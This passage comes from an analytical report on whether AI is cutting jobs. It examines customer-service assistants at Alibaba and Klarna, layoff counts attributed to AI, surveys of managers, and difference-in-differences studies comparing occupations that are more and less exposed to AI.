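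Alibaba's staff gained much less from a similar tool in early 2024. Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job. Alibaba chose about half of them at random to receive AI suggestions. The others kept the existing software, which displayed the customer's order history and let them search a library of prewritten replies. Access to the suggestions shortened the average chat by 1.1%, compared with 8.5% at the US company, and made no detectable difference to repeat contacts.

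Workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. In those chats, Ni and colleagues estimate that the suggestions reduced length by 4.1%, still less than half the effect at the US company. The library of ready-made replies may already have provided much of what the AI offered. The US company also had more time to save on diagnosis, because its technical problems took about 40 minutes, while a chat at Alibaba took around eight and followed fairly standard procedures.

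### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, according to the announcement in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*.

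Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company bought customer service from outside suppliers, so the 700 were not Klarna employees. He said it had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000". Klarna's own payroll would not show this reduction, and the suppliers could have moved some of the agents to other clients.

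"The work of 700 agents" could mean the number of people it would take to hold all the assistant's conversations, which compares the assistant with no automation. It could also mean the fall in the number of agents Klarna needs, which is what Siemiatkowski described. The second meaning compares the assistant with the old tools, because they were already running when Klarna needed 3,000 people.

The arithmetic also fits the second meaning better. If 700 people shared 2.3 million conversations a month, each would handle about 3,300, with just under three minutes for each conversation in a 160-hour month. If each conversation had taken 11 minutes of one person's time, Klarna would have needed about 2,600 people. The 11 minutes probably include waiting, and staff can handle several chats at once, so this doesn't prove that older tools would have finished many of the conversations. But the assistant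 handled two-thirds of the chats, while the need for agents fell by only 23%, or 700 out of 3,000. Possible reasons are that the assistant took mostly short chats and that some of the 3,000 agents were answering phone calls or emails.

Klarna expected its assistant to save $40 million that year. Siemiatkowski defined this saving as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. A budget can be a better baseline than the previous year's bill because it can allow for growth. This one is sound only if Klarna set it without anticipating the assistant and did not budget more than it needed.

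In its announcement, Klarna did not say how many of these chats its help pages and earlier software had already been resolving. Without that containment rate, readers can't tell how much of the assistant's two-thirds share was an addition to what the older tools did. Klarna also did not say how many of the 2.3 million conversations customers had abandoned, or how many were questions they would not have asked a person. Siemiatkowski said staff already had an AI "co-pilot" to speed up their work, so the headcount of 3,000 agents may already have reflected some effect of new AI.

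An older trend would have little effect on the 2024 figure because the assistant had been running for only a month. Even if Klarna's need for agents had already been falling by 5% a year, it would have fallen by only about 12 agents in that month.

The later figure is harder to interpret. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reported. That is 22% more agents than the 700 claimed 21 months earlier. If the number of chats also grew by 22%, an assistant with the same containment rate would reach 853 without any improvement. Computer Weekly reported that Klarna's quarterly revenue more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, though chats may not have grown as fast. Klarna's older tools might also have improved over those 21 months if it had kept relying on them.

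In its results for the same quarter, Klarna (2025) also attributed efficiency gains to AI and reported that revenue per employee had tripled since 2022. This before-and-after figure covers the whole company and is weak evidence about customer service. If the suppliers' agents were never in Klarna's headcount, replacing them would not change revenue per employee.

By then Klarna had scaled back its plans to replace human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that the company had "overpivoted" on AI. On the earnings call where he gave the 853 figure, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna continued to see "very demonstrable value" from the assistant and to invest in it. He had told CBS News in 2024 that customers should always be able to speak to a person, and that none of the roughly 800 employees Klarna laid off in 2022 had worked in customer service.

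The assistant could be doing as much work as Siemiatkowski says even though Klarna needs more people than it had planned. But any agents Klarna brings back to deal with the assistant's failures must be subtracted from the 853. The number of agents its suppliers now provide per customer served would be a better measure of the net reduction.

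## Can company statements show which technology cut the jobs?

Klarna has published figures that outsiders can argue about, but most employers that blame AI for job cuts give only a number of jobs and a reason. Analysts add up these numbers, and neither they nor the employers have to estimate how many of the jobs would have disappeared without AI.

### Counts of stated reasons

Two economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps a similar count for US employers. Its total from 2023 through November 2026 was 214,218, including 20,992 in November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese account of the firm's figures. Through October,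 its total was about 193,000, 7% lower than Goldman's, although both counts rely on employers' own statements.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists each announced cut under a single reason, and the cuts for all the reasons add up exactly to the year's total of 1,206,374. The invented company that lost 80 support jobs in a year would have added 80 to the AI count if it had announced them as AI layoffs, and none if it had called them a restructuring, even though an estimated 31 or so of those jobs were lost because of its AI agent.

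Stated reasons also miss some causes almost entirely. Of the 1.2 million cuts in 2025, employers attributed 20 to relocation abroad and 272 to outsourcing to another US company. Offshoring almost certainly eliminated more than 20 US jobs. Employers probably announced many of the offshoring cuts as restructuring or cost-cutting, which together account for 215,000 cuts.

The report also doesn't clearly separate new AI from older automation. It lists 54,836 cuts under "Artificial Intelligence" and another 20,219 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which could include jobs replaced by either a new phone menu or a language model. According to Econbrowser's *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026), including the second category would raise AI's share of the year's cuts from 4.5% to 6.2%.

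The monthly figures vary widely. The May and October figures come from Lichtenberg, the June figure from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), and the November figure from CFi.CN.

| Month in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The count depends heavily on when a few large employers make announcements, so its thirtyfold fall between May and October does not mean that language models became that much less useful. An announcement can also cover years of cuts. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. CFi.CN describes this as a plan for automation. Much of that work is making and shipping goods,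 so machinery may replace more of these workers than language models do, and some of the jobs might have gone by 2030 anyway.

Goldman's total is small compared with normal layoffs. It averages about 5,000 a month over 42 months, which is about one in 300 of the 1.567 million people US employers laid off or discharged in October 2026 (Carter 2026, *Job Market*). Even May's 38,579 would be only 2.5% of October's layoffs. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin 2026) reports that the monthly rate of layoffs and discharges was 1%, near its historic low.

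However, most layoffs involve no public announcement. Challenger counted 43,994 announced cuts for all reasons in October, less than 3% of the number of people who lost their jobs that month, so its count could miss many AI layoffs at smaller employers. Applying AI's share of announced cuts to all layoffs does not solve the problem. That share was 21% in the first eleven months of 2026, which would imply over 300,000 AI layoffs a month. Total layoffs are so low that this could be right only if other causes of layoffs had almost disappeared at the same time.

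### The charge of AI washing

Critics accuse some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they made for other reasons. A company that has hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in the firm's *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) that the market appeared to reward companies that mentioned AI. Fortune (2026), covering an Oxford Economics report sceptical of AI layoffs, quotes a critic who noticed that companies often say they expect AI to cover the work when they have not yet got it to do so.

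The totals are consistent with the charge that companies relabelled ordinary layoffs as AI layoffs. Relabelling alone would raise the AI count without raising the total. Cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 were 160% higher than a year earlier, while all announced cuts fell by 41%. Much of that fall came from the end of mass cuts linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, but the total still fell by 19% with the DOGE cuts excluded from the 2025 figure. This is weak evidence, because the same pattern would appear if AI layoffs were genuine and other causes had eased.

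Since March 2025, New York state's labour department has asked employers that file notice of a mass layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, according to the National Law Review. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). This would be strong evidence of AI washing if the same companies had publicly blamed AI for the same layoffs, but the totals don't show whether they did.

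The zero is also hard to believe. The question is only whether automation of any kind, including the older tools, contributed to the layoffs, and it would be surprising if it had contributed to none of them at more than 160 companies. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* suggests that companies may leave the box empty because admitting they replaced people with AI could hurt their reputation.

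Some AI claims should still be taken seriously. Employers gave other reasons for about 95% of the cuts they announced in 2025. If naming AI were an easy way to please investors, more would probably have named it. A support department can also need fewer people after installing an AI agent, as T-Tech's experiment showed. AI washing probably inflates the count of AI job cuts, but nobody has measured by how much.

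Some layoffs don't fit either account. According to Lichtenberg, Challenger argued in April 2026 that money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. Suppose a company lays off 100 support staff to pay for data centres. Its spending on AI caused the layoffs, but no software has taken over their calls. The 100 jobs belong in an estimate of AI's effect on employment but not in an estimate of automation.

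### What managers can report

Managers who answer a survey have less reason to impress investors, and they know which tools their company uses. The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders in July and August 2026, and 21% said their organisations had cut the number of human agents because of AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that those organisations had cut an average of 16.7% of their agents in the previous 18 months. If all 275 organisations were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of their combined agents, or a little over 2% a year.

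The average cut is based on only about 58 organisations. Even if Gartner had chosen the leaders at random, the 21% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. It is therefore statistically indistinguishable from the 20% in Gartner's *Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025), which is based on a survey of 321 leaders in October 2025.

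A manager can usually tell whether cuts followed the installation of an AI agent or the loss of a client, but will find it much harder to know how many human agents the company would have needed with its older tools. If an organisation's staff had already been shrinking by 3% a year, that trend would account for 4.5 points of a 16.7% fall over 18 months, leaving about 12 points. The published average does not show whether managers subtracted earlier trends. Some managers may also count speech recognition or a rule-based chatbot as AI.

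The answers can also understate AI's effect. In the 2025 survey, 55% of leaders reported stable staffing while serving more customers. Some of them may have avoided hiring because of AI, yet they could truthfully say that AI had not reduced the number of agents.

Managers often reduce staff without layoffs. In the 2026 survey, 45% reported a hiring freeze and 20% reported forced reductions. In a call centre where a third of the staff leave each year, a complete freeze shrinks the staff by about a sixth in six months, as much as the average AI-related cut in the survey. CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* reports a separate Gartner finding that 63% of service leaders were reducing frontline staff through attrition. A freeze might be a response to AI, a weak market or both.

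Of the leaders surveyed in 2026, 7% said they had rehired people after earlier job cuts. If all of them had made those cuts because of AI, a third of the organisations that cut jobs for that reason have at least partly reversed them. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of customer service organisations had received the return they expected from AI. This supports critics who say companies cut jobs in anticipation of what AI would do.

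Gartner could get closer to a counterfactual baseline by asking managers how many agents their organisation would employ today if it had kept its 2022 software. Managers would have to guess, but their answers would be estimates of that baseline.

### When the meaning of "AI" changes

Another common argument compares job losses with the spread of AI. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that 25.0% of workplaces were using AI in late 2026, according to Lichtenberg. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question to cover AI "in any business function", so earlier figures are not directly comparable with this one.

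Suppose that out of every 1,000 businesses, 100 use AI in the products they sell and another 80 use it only for other purposes, such as answering customers. If a survey question covers only the first group and a later version covers both, measured adoption rises from 10% to 18% even though no more businesses are using AI. An analyst comparing these figures with employment could mistake the increase for a sudden spread of new AI.

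Even if a survey's wording stays the same, respondents can change what they call AI. A bank that added speech recognition to its phone menu in 2003 may have called it interactive voice response then and may call it AI now. A company may also relabel its older machine learning software as AI. Suppose 180 of 1,000 businesses answer yes, but 60 of them have only older tools like these. The true share using new AI is then 12%, not the survey's 18%.

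This error can make AI's effect look either smaller or larger. Suppose all the businesses are the same size, language models cut support staff by 10% at the 120 that use them, and the older tools cause no further cuts. An analyst who compares all 180 supposed adopters with the rest will find a cut of only 6.7%. Another analyst might multiply the 10% from a good experiment by the survey's 18% and get a loss of 1.8% across all businesses, when the true loss is 1.2%.

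A yes answer also shows little about how much AI a business uses. A business where one person drafts letters with a language model counts the same as one where an AI agent answers most of the phone calls.

### Jobs that nobody announces

Some companies exaggerate AI's role in job cuts and others hide it, so counts based on their statements contain errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The counts also miss jobs that employers decide never to create, such as junior posts that once went to young workers, because nobody announces them.

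The Philippine outsourcing industry shows how large this gap can be. In 2022 its trade association planned for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, but it now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). That is 360,000 to 650,000 fewer jobs than planned, although actual employment has kept growing, to about 1.9 million in 2025. The association's president blamed AI adoption, changes in what clients buy and stronger foreign competition. The 2022 plan was partly an ambition, so it is a weaker baseline than an official forecast.

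The research firm Cavell expects the number of contact centre agents worldwide to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. Sellers reports that, in Cavell's model, automation also prevents about 1.9 million further jobs from being created. Layoff counts would not include those jobs, and the estimate does not separate language models from older automation tools.

Goldman estimated with its own model that, as of June 2026, AI was reducing employment by a net of about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the monthly average in its layoff count. But Challenger counted 101,743 AI-attributed cuts in the first half of that year, or about 17,000 a month. Layoff counts are therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for the number of jobs lost, especially since a net figure also subtracts any jobs that AI creates.

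### Records that would make a claim checkable

A New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would require employers to disclose AI or automation as a factor in workforce reductions. Disclosure would make it harder for a company to give investors and the state different accounts, but it would not supply a baseline. A company would need to publish most of the following records for outsiders to check how many support jobs were cut because of its AI.

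| Record | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Monthly number of people answering customers, over several years, including contractors and staff abroad | The old trend, and whether jobs moved to another country or payroll |
| Customers' requests for help, by type | Whether demand changed |
| Launch date of each automated tool, and the share of contacts it finished | What menus, help pages and older chatbots were already doing |
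| Results for customers randomly kept on the old tools | How much the new model added |
| Hires, departures, transfers, layoffs and withdrawn vacancies | Jobs lost without a layoff, and cuts later reversed |
| The staffing plan from before the decision to use AI | Whether the company had already planned the cuts |
| Repeat contacts, abandoned contacts and waiting times | Whether the AI did the work or service got worse |

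The results for customers kept on the old tools would be the most valuable, because they require no assumption about how long an old trend would have lasted. Companies may already have some of these records. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, advises employers to choose a measure of success and test AI against the status quo. A company that wanted to keep its size secret could publish its numbers of staff and customer contacts as percentages of their first-month levels, which would be enough to calculate the trends.

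## How can a comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs allow for earlier trends?

Official employment figures are lower when employers decide not to create jobs, even if no employer announces that decision. Many researchers therefore use these figures to compare occupations with high and low AI exposure scores before and after ChatGPT's release. If the more exposed occupations fall behind after the release, new AI may be the reason, but those occupations may also have been falling behind for years. Economists have several ways to allow for an earlier trend, each based on a different assumption about how that trend would have continued without new AI.

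### Building an exposure score

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted occupations into four categories of exposure, from low to very high. It combined five scores that other researchers had built, as BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains. One team asked survey respondents whether ten uses of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require. Two teams asked human experts or language models whether AI could at least halve the time each task in an occupation takes. Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic matched people's conversations with their AI systems to the work done in each occupation.

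A score based on tasks is simple to calculate. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for four of them, could do the same for another four only with extra software, and can't help with the last two. If tasks that need extra software count half, the score is (4 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6. The score is 0.8 if they count in full and 0.4 if they don't count at all.

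Because the five scores use different scales, BLS converted each one to a percentile rank. It took the median rank among the scores for what AI could do and the median rank among the scores for actual use. An algorithm grouped occupations with similar results. Some scores did not cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks from the other data.

Ranks only show how occupations compare with each other. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, no occupation would change category. The scores for what AI could do are based on the technology of mid-2023 at the latest, before companies had today's AI agents. All five treat tasks as separate, although a job in which AI can do nine tasks out of ten may still need a person for the tenth.

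The level of a job's exposure score also depends heavily on which model does the rating. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026), nine language models rated the same British jobs. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% across the models. The models agreed much better on the order of the jobs, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between their rankings, where 1 means the same order. Researchers can therefore compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, but a claim that some percentage of jobs is "highly exposed" means little.

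### Do high scores mark jobs that older software was already replacing?

Across the whole workforce, the jobs most exposed to new AI are mostly not the ones most exposed to older automation. Henseke and colleagues found that their ranking of jobs by exposure to new AI had a correlation of −0.58 with a well-known 2017 index of automation risk and −0.47 with a measure of exposure to robots. Research managers and IT professionals came near the top of the ranking, and building labourers came last.

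*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) estimated how much of each US occupation's work AI could do before ChatGPT and how much AI agents could do by 2026. On its 100-point scale, exposure rose by 58 points for medical transcriptionists and 57 for software developers. It rose by an average of 41 points in office and administrative work, where employment was already declining. A group of exposed jobs therefore includes both occupations that older software had been shrinking and occupations it had helped to create, and the group's earlier trend depends on the proportion of each.

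Dominski and colleagues use the rise in exposure instead of its level, which excludes what older machine learning could already do. The rise correlates at 0.71 with the share of an occupation's workers who say they use generative AI, while the score from before ChatGPT has a correlation of about zero. This makes the score a better measure of new AI, but it doesn't account for earlier trends, because an occupation like medical transcription can have both a large rise in exposure and a long earlier decline.

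High exposure scores also indicate desk work in general. In the British data, exposed workers were more likely to use other kinds of software, and adjusting for that software use reduced the link between exposure and reported AI use by about a third.

Economists had the same problem with computers. *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) used three large German surveys to check the finding that people who used computers at work earned more. It found a wage gap about as large as the one found in the United States, but also large gaps for people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils, and for people who worked sitting down. Pencils presumably did not raise anyone's pay. Better-paid people were more likely to have jobs that involved pencils, and the same could be true of computers. According to *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007),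 research on how computer use affects wages "effectively came to a halt" after this result.

If higher interest rates or changes in remote work hurt desk jobs after 2022, a comparison based on exposure could make the harm look like an effect of AI. Unlike the early computer studies, studies of exposure can follow the same occupations over time. This removes permanent differences between desk jobs and other jobs, but not differences in their trends.

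### Difference-in-differences and parallel trends

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, start from the standard difference-in-differences equation:

Y_it = α_i + δ_t + β·W_it + ε_it

Y_it is the outcome, such as the unemployment rate, in occupation i and month t, and W_it is 1 for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. The other symbols mean the same as in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' equation for support workers, with occupations in place of workers, so β is now the estimated effect of exposure. With two groups and two dates, the estimate is a subtraction:

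β = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The change in the unexposed group is used to estimate how the exposed group would have changed without ChatGPT. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is right only under parallel trends, the assumption that without ChatGPT the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. This assumption allows the groups to start at different levels. Nobody can check it directly for the years after 2022.

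Suppose employment in exposed jobs falls by 1% a year and employment in other jobs grows by 1% a year. A new technology arrives at the end of year 0 and has no effect. In the table, employment in both groups is set to 100 in year 0.

| Year | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 103.1 | 97.1 | +6 |
| −2 | 102.0 | 98.0 | +4 |
| −1 | 101.0 | 99.0 | +2 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
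| 1 | 99.0 | 101.0 | −2 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 102.0 | −4 |
| 3 | 97.0 | 103.0 | −6 |

Between year 0 and year 3, the exposed jobs lose 3 points and the others gain 3, so the method gives an effect of −6 points. After six years it would give −12. Rambachan and Roth (2019) note in *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* that this kind of bias generally accumulates, so long-run estimates are usually more fragile than short-run ones. A false effect that grows every year is also easy to mistake for the effect of a technology that is gradually spreading.

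### Looking for a trend before the event

In an event study, an analyst estimates the gap in each period, rather than a single β, and plots the results. In the invented example, the plot would be a straight line that slopes down through year 0. If trends had been parallel and the technology had mattered, the line would be flat until year 0 and fall afterwards.

The event study by Chen and colleagues showed clearly that unemployment in exposed and unexposed occupations had been moving differently before ChatGPT. The simple method estimated that exposure raised unemployment by 1.2 percentage points, which they considered unlikely to be causal. The pandemic may explain part of the earlier difference. According to Dominski and colleagues, the unemployment rate rose in spring 2020 by about 16 percentage points in the least exposed quarter of occupations and by about 5 in the most exposed. As the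 less exposed jobs recovered, the exposed ones would have looked worse by comparison even if nothing had happened to them.

The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs can look steady before the event even when their trends differ. Roth (2020), in *Pre-test with Caution*, ran simulations based on papers from three leading economics journals. For many of those papers, the usual test would miss, half the time, a trend big enough to produce an effect about as large as the one reported.

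Studies that pass the test can have more bias than the trend alone would cause. In the invented example, the gap falls by 2 points a year. Suppose sampling error puts the gap at +1.5 in year 0, when its true value is 0. The fall from year −1 then appears to be only 0.5 points, so the analyst sees little sign of a trend. But the same error makes the fall from year 0 to year 1 appear to be 3.5 points instead of 2, which enlarges the false effect. In some of Roth's simulations, the bias among results that passed the test was more than twice the usual bias.

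Another check is to apply the same method to a placebo period, between two dates before the technology existed. Comparing year −3 with year 0 in the invented example gives −6 points, the same as the supposed effect, which is a clear warning that an earlier trend may explain it. This check needs an earlier period that was reasonably normal, and it can't detect a new shock. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, points out that another shock can push two groups apart after the event even if they moved together before it.

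### Subtracting a fitted trend

An analyst who finds an earlier trend can fit a line to it and subtract that line from the later results, but Rambachan and Roth note that this works only if the trend would have stayed exactly linear. In the invented example, a fall of 2 points a year extrapolates to −6 in year 3, and subtracting this leaves an effect of zero, which is correct. But if older software had fewer tasks left to automate, the gap might have widened by only 1 point a year, to −3. A fall to −6 would then include a real effect of −3, and subtracting the line would remove it.

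British job adverts show how much can depend on the shape of the trend. Henseke and colleagues compared occupations within the same broad type of work that were about half the exposure ranking apart. From early 2023 to mid-2025, live adverts for the more exposed occupations fell by about 16% relative to those for the less exposed ones, and new adverts fell by about 14% on the same basis.

The estimates for the years before ChatGPT should have been close to zero, but in logarithms they averaged +0.096 for live adverts and +0.174 for new ones. This means that between 2017 and mid-2022, exposed occupations had on average about 10% more live adverts and 19% more new ones, relative to other occupations, than they had just before ChatGPT's release. For new adverts, this relative decline before the release was at least as large as the one after it.

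Most of that earlier decline had happened by the summer of 2020. In logarithms, the gap in new adverts was between +0.24 and +0.31 in 2017–19 and about zero in the third quarter of 2020. Extending a straight-line trend from 2018 to just before ChatGPT's release would predict a further fall of about 0.11 by early 2024. The estimated fall after the release is 0.147, so subtracting the predicted fall leaves about 0.04. If the trend had already ended in 2020, nothing should be subtracted from the 0.147. An early end fits the dates better, but it suggests that the pandemic had closed the gap, and the pandemic's after-effects could also have influenced adverts after 2022.

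Remote work is a more serious problem for the British result. The correlation between an occupation's exposure and the share of its staff who work from home is 0.82. When Henseke and colleagues allowed jobs suited to remote work to follow their own path over time, the estimate for new adverts went from −0.137 to +0.094, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate was significantly positive with ratings from seven language models and slightly negative with ratings from the other two. They concluded that the data could not identify an effect of generative AI. The data can't rule one out either, because exposure and remote work are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

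### Choosing a comparison group with the same past

An analyst can also look for unexposed jobs that were already on the same path as the exposed ones. If no single occupation matches, a mix of several can be used. Suppose an exposed occupation was shrinking by 1% a year, while one unexposed occupation was shrinking by 3% and another was growing by 1%. An equal mix of the two unexposed occupations was shrinking by about 1% a year, so it can serve as a synthetic comparison group.

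Chen and colleagues built such a group for each exposed occupation, giving more weight to the unexposed occupations and earlier months that made the best match. The estimated effect on unemployment fell from 1.2 points to 0.2. The estimated gain in weekly earnings hardly changed, going from about $95 to $89. Earlier trends had affected the unemployment estimate much more than the earnings estimate, as the event-study plots had suggested.

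Two occupations can have the same past trend for different reasons, however. If the occupation that shrank by 3% was a factory trade losing work to imports, and the imports then stop, it will recover and no longer show what would have happened to the exposed job. Roth also cites research showing that matching on past outcomes can introduce bias, because some of the similarity may be due to chance and disappear afterwards. Clerical jobs that were already declining because of software are the natural match for customer service, but their employers probably use language models too. If AI removes 5% of customer service jobs and 3% of clerical jobs, the comparison gives an effect of only 2 percentage points.

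### How large a break in trend would overturn the result?

In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2023) propose limiting how far the counterfactual trend could depart from the earlier one, rather than choosing a single path for it. The analyst then calculates the range of effects possible within that limit.

One kind of limit is based on the largest yearly divergence between the groups before the event. Suppose the gap in the invented example had widened by 2 points a year before the event and then reached −9 in year 3. If the groups could not have diverged by more than 2 points in any later year, other causes could account for at most 6 points in either direction, and the effect would lie between −15 and −3. If they could have diverged by 3 points a year, 1.5 times the earlier maximum, other causes could explain the entire −9. Rambachan and Roth call this multiple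 the breakdown value.

Another option is to limit how much the slope of the trend can change from year to year. If the old slope of −2 had continued, the gap would have reached −6. If the slope had steepened by half a point each year, to −2.5, −3 and −3.5, the gap would have reached −9 with no effect from the technology. The breakdown value is therefore half a point a year. If the old trend could easily have steepened that much, the result is not convincing evidence that the technology had an effect.

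These examples ignore sampling error, which the full method accounts for. The guide to *HonestDiD*, the software that implements the method, applies it to US states that expanded Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) in 2014. The outcome is the share of low-income, childless adults who had health insurance that year.

| Largest later divergence, as a multiple of the largest earlier one | Possible effect on the share insured |
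|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.4 to +6.7 points |
| 1 | +1.7 to +7.2 points |
| 1.5 | +0.9 to +8.0 points |
| 2 | −0.1 to +8.8 points |

The conclusion that the expansion raised coverage survives until the later divergence can be about twice as large as the worst earlier one.

Allowing for earlier trends in this way makes the estimate less precise, and the range widens with every year after the event. The method also works only if the earlier period is informative. If the data include spring 2020, when unemployment in the least and most exposed jobs diverged by about 11 points, a rule based on the largest earlier divergence will allow almost any result.

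### Why no single date works

All of these methods need a date that separates "before" from "after". Chen and colleagues used November 2022 but acknowledged that companies adopted language models gradually and unevenly, so their estimate describes the average response to the technology's availability. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) reviews versions of the method for events that reach different groups at different times. However, official employment data don't record when each employer began using language models.

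The technology also kept improving after its release. Dominski and colleagues estimate that AI's average exposure score across occupations was 12 points before ChatGPT, 27 with the first chatbots, 36 with models that reason step by step and 45 with AI agents. They date widespread workplace use of these three kinds of system to March 2023, January 2025 and January 2026, respectively. If chatbots removed no jobs in their first two years and agents removed 6% in the third, a study that averaged all three years would report a loss of 2%, although no single year had a loss of that size.

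Researchers can instead let each occupation's exposure rise at each of these dates and see whether its employment changes at the same times. Using this method, Dominski and colleagues found that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 5% for each standard deviation of exposure. The dates are still approximate, and any other event in early 2025 or early 2026 that affected exposed jobs more than others would distort the result.

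Employers can also act before a technology arrives. Suppose two groups of jobs have always moved together, but employers expect AI agents next year and start leaving vacancies in one group unfilled. The gap between the groups is 0 in year −1 and −2 points in year 0. After the agents arrive, it widens to −8 by year 3. The full effect is −8 points, but an analyst who measures from year 0 will find only −6. Another analyst may treat the fall in year 0 as an old trend, extend it by 2 points a year and conclude that the agents had no effect.

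This would have mattered little for ChatGPT's release, which few employers had planned for. It could matter much more for AI agents, because companies had been reading about them for months before they could use them.

### Placebo periods in a US study

Dominski and colleagues used several of these remedies on the US government's monthly household survey. They mainly compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. For each additional 12 points of exposure, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% relative to other occupations. Total employment showed no clear change. Unemployment among young workers did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer of them rather than laying more off.

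The placebo test compares the period from late 2021 through the third quarter of 2022 with the same quarters three years earlier, before the pandemic. The estimate for young workers was −0.7%, so exposed occupations apparently had not already been losing them. This is good evidence against a long-running trend, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 4.6% to a rise of about 3.4%, so an earlier trend could still account for somewhat more than half of the 8%.

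The placebo periods also span the pandemic, so two opposite changes could have cancelled each other out. If exposed jobs had been losing young workers for years while the pandemic did more lasting damage to young people's jobs in restaurants and shops, the comparison could come out near zero. The pandemic can distort such comparisons. Dominski and colleagues find that exposed jobs seem to lose young workers over three-year periods that begin in 2020 or 2021, but they attribute this to less exposed jobs recovering from an unusually low starting point.

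Office and administrative jobs employ only 13% of young workers but account for 42% of the estimated decline, with customer service contributing the most. Computer jobs, where exposure rose the most, account for 2%. The decline is concentrated in the kind of work that older software had also been automating. However, when Dominski and colleagues compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as office work, the decline was slightly larger, at about 9%. A general decline in office work can't explain that result, because it would affect both sides of the comparison.

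The choice of comparison group still matters. About two-fifths of the 8% comes from occupations whose exposure rose less than average, such as healthcare jobs where the number of young workers held steady or grew. If hospitals were hiring because the population is ageing, part of the apparent damage to exposed jobs is actually growth in healthcare jobs.

Controlling for remote work weakens the US estimate less than the British one. Controlling for changes in the share of people in each occupation who worked from home left the US estimate almost the same. Also controlling for the initial share reduced it to about 4.6% and made it only marginally significant. Remote work could therefore account for a substantial part of the decline among young workers, though probably not all of it.

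## Did jobs exposed to AI weaken before ChatGPT?

The placebo test by Dominski and colleagues left some doubt about whether exposed occupations had already been losing young workers before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Two studies with far more data find that exposed jobs did weaken relative to other jobs before then. One, using unemployment records, finds that exposed workers' risk of unemployment rose from early 2022 and then levelled off, which suggests that language models were not the main cause. The other, using payroll records, finds however that young people's employment in exposed jobs was still falling further behind in mid-2026.

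### Unemployment claims from early 2022

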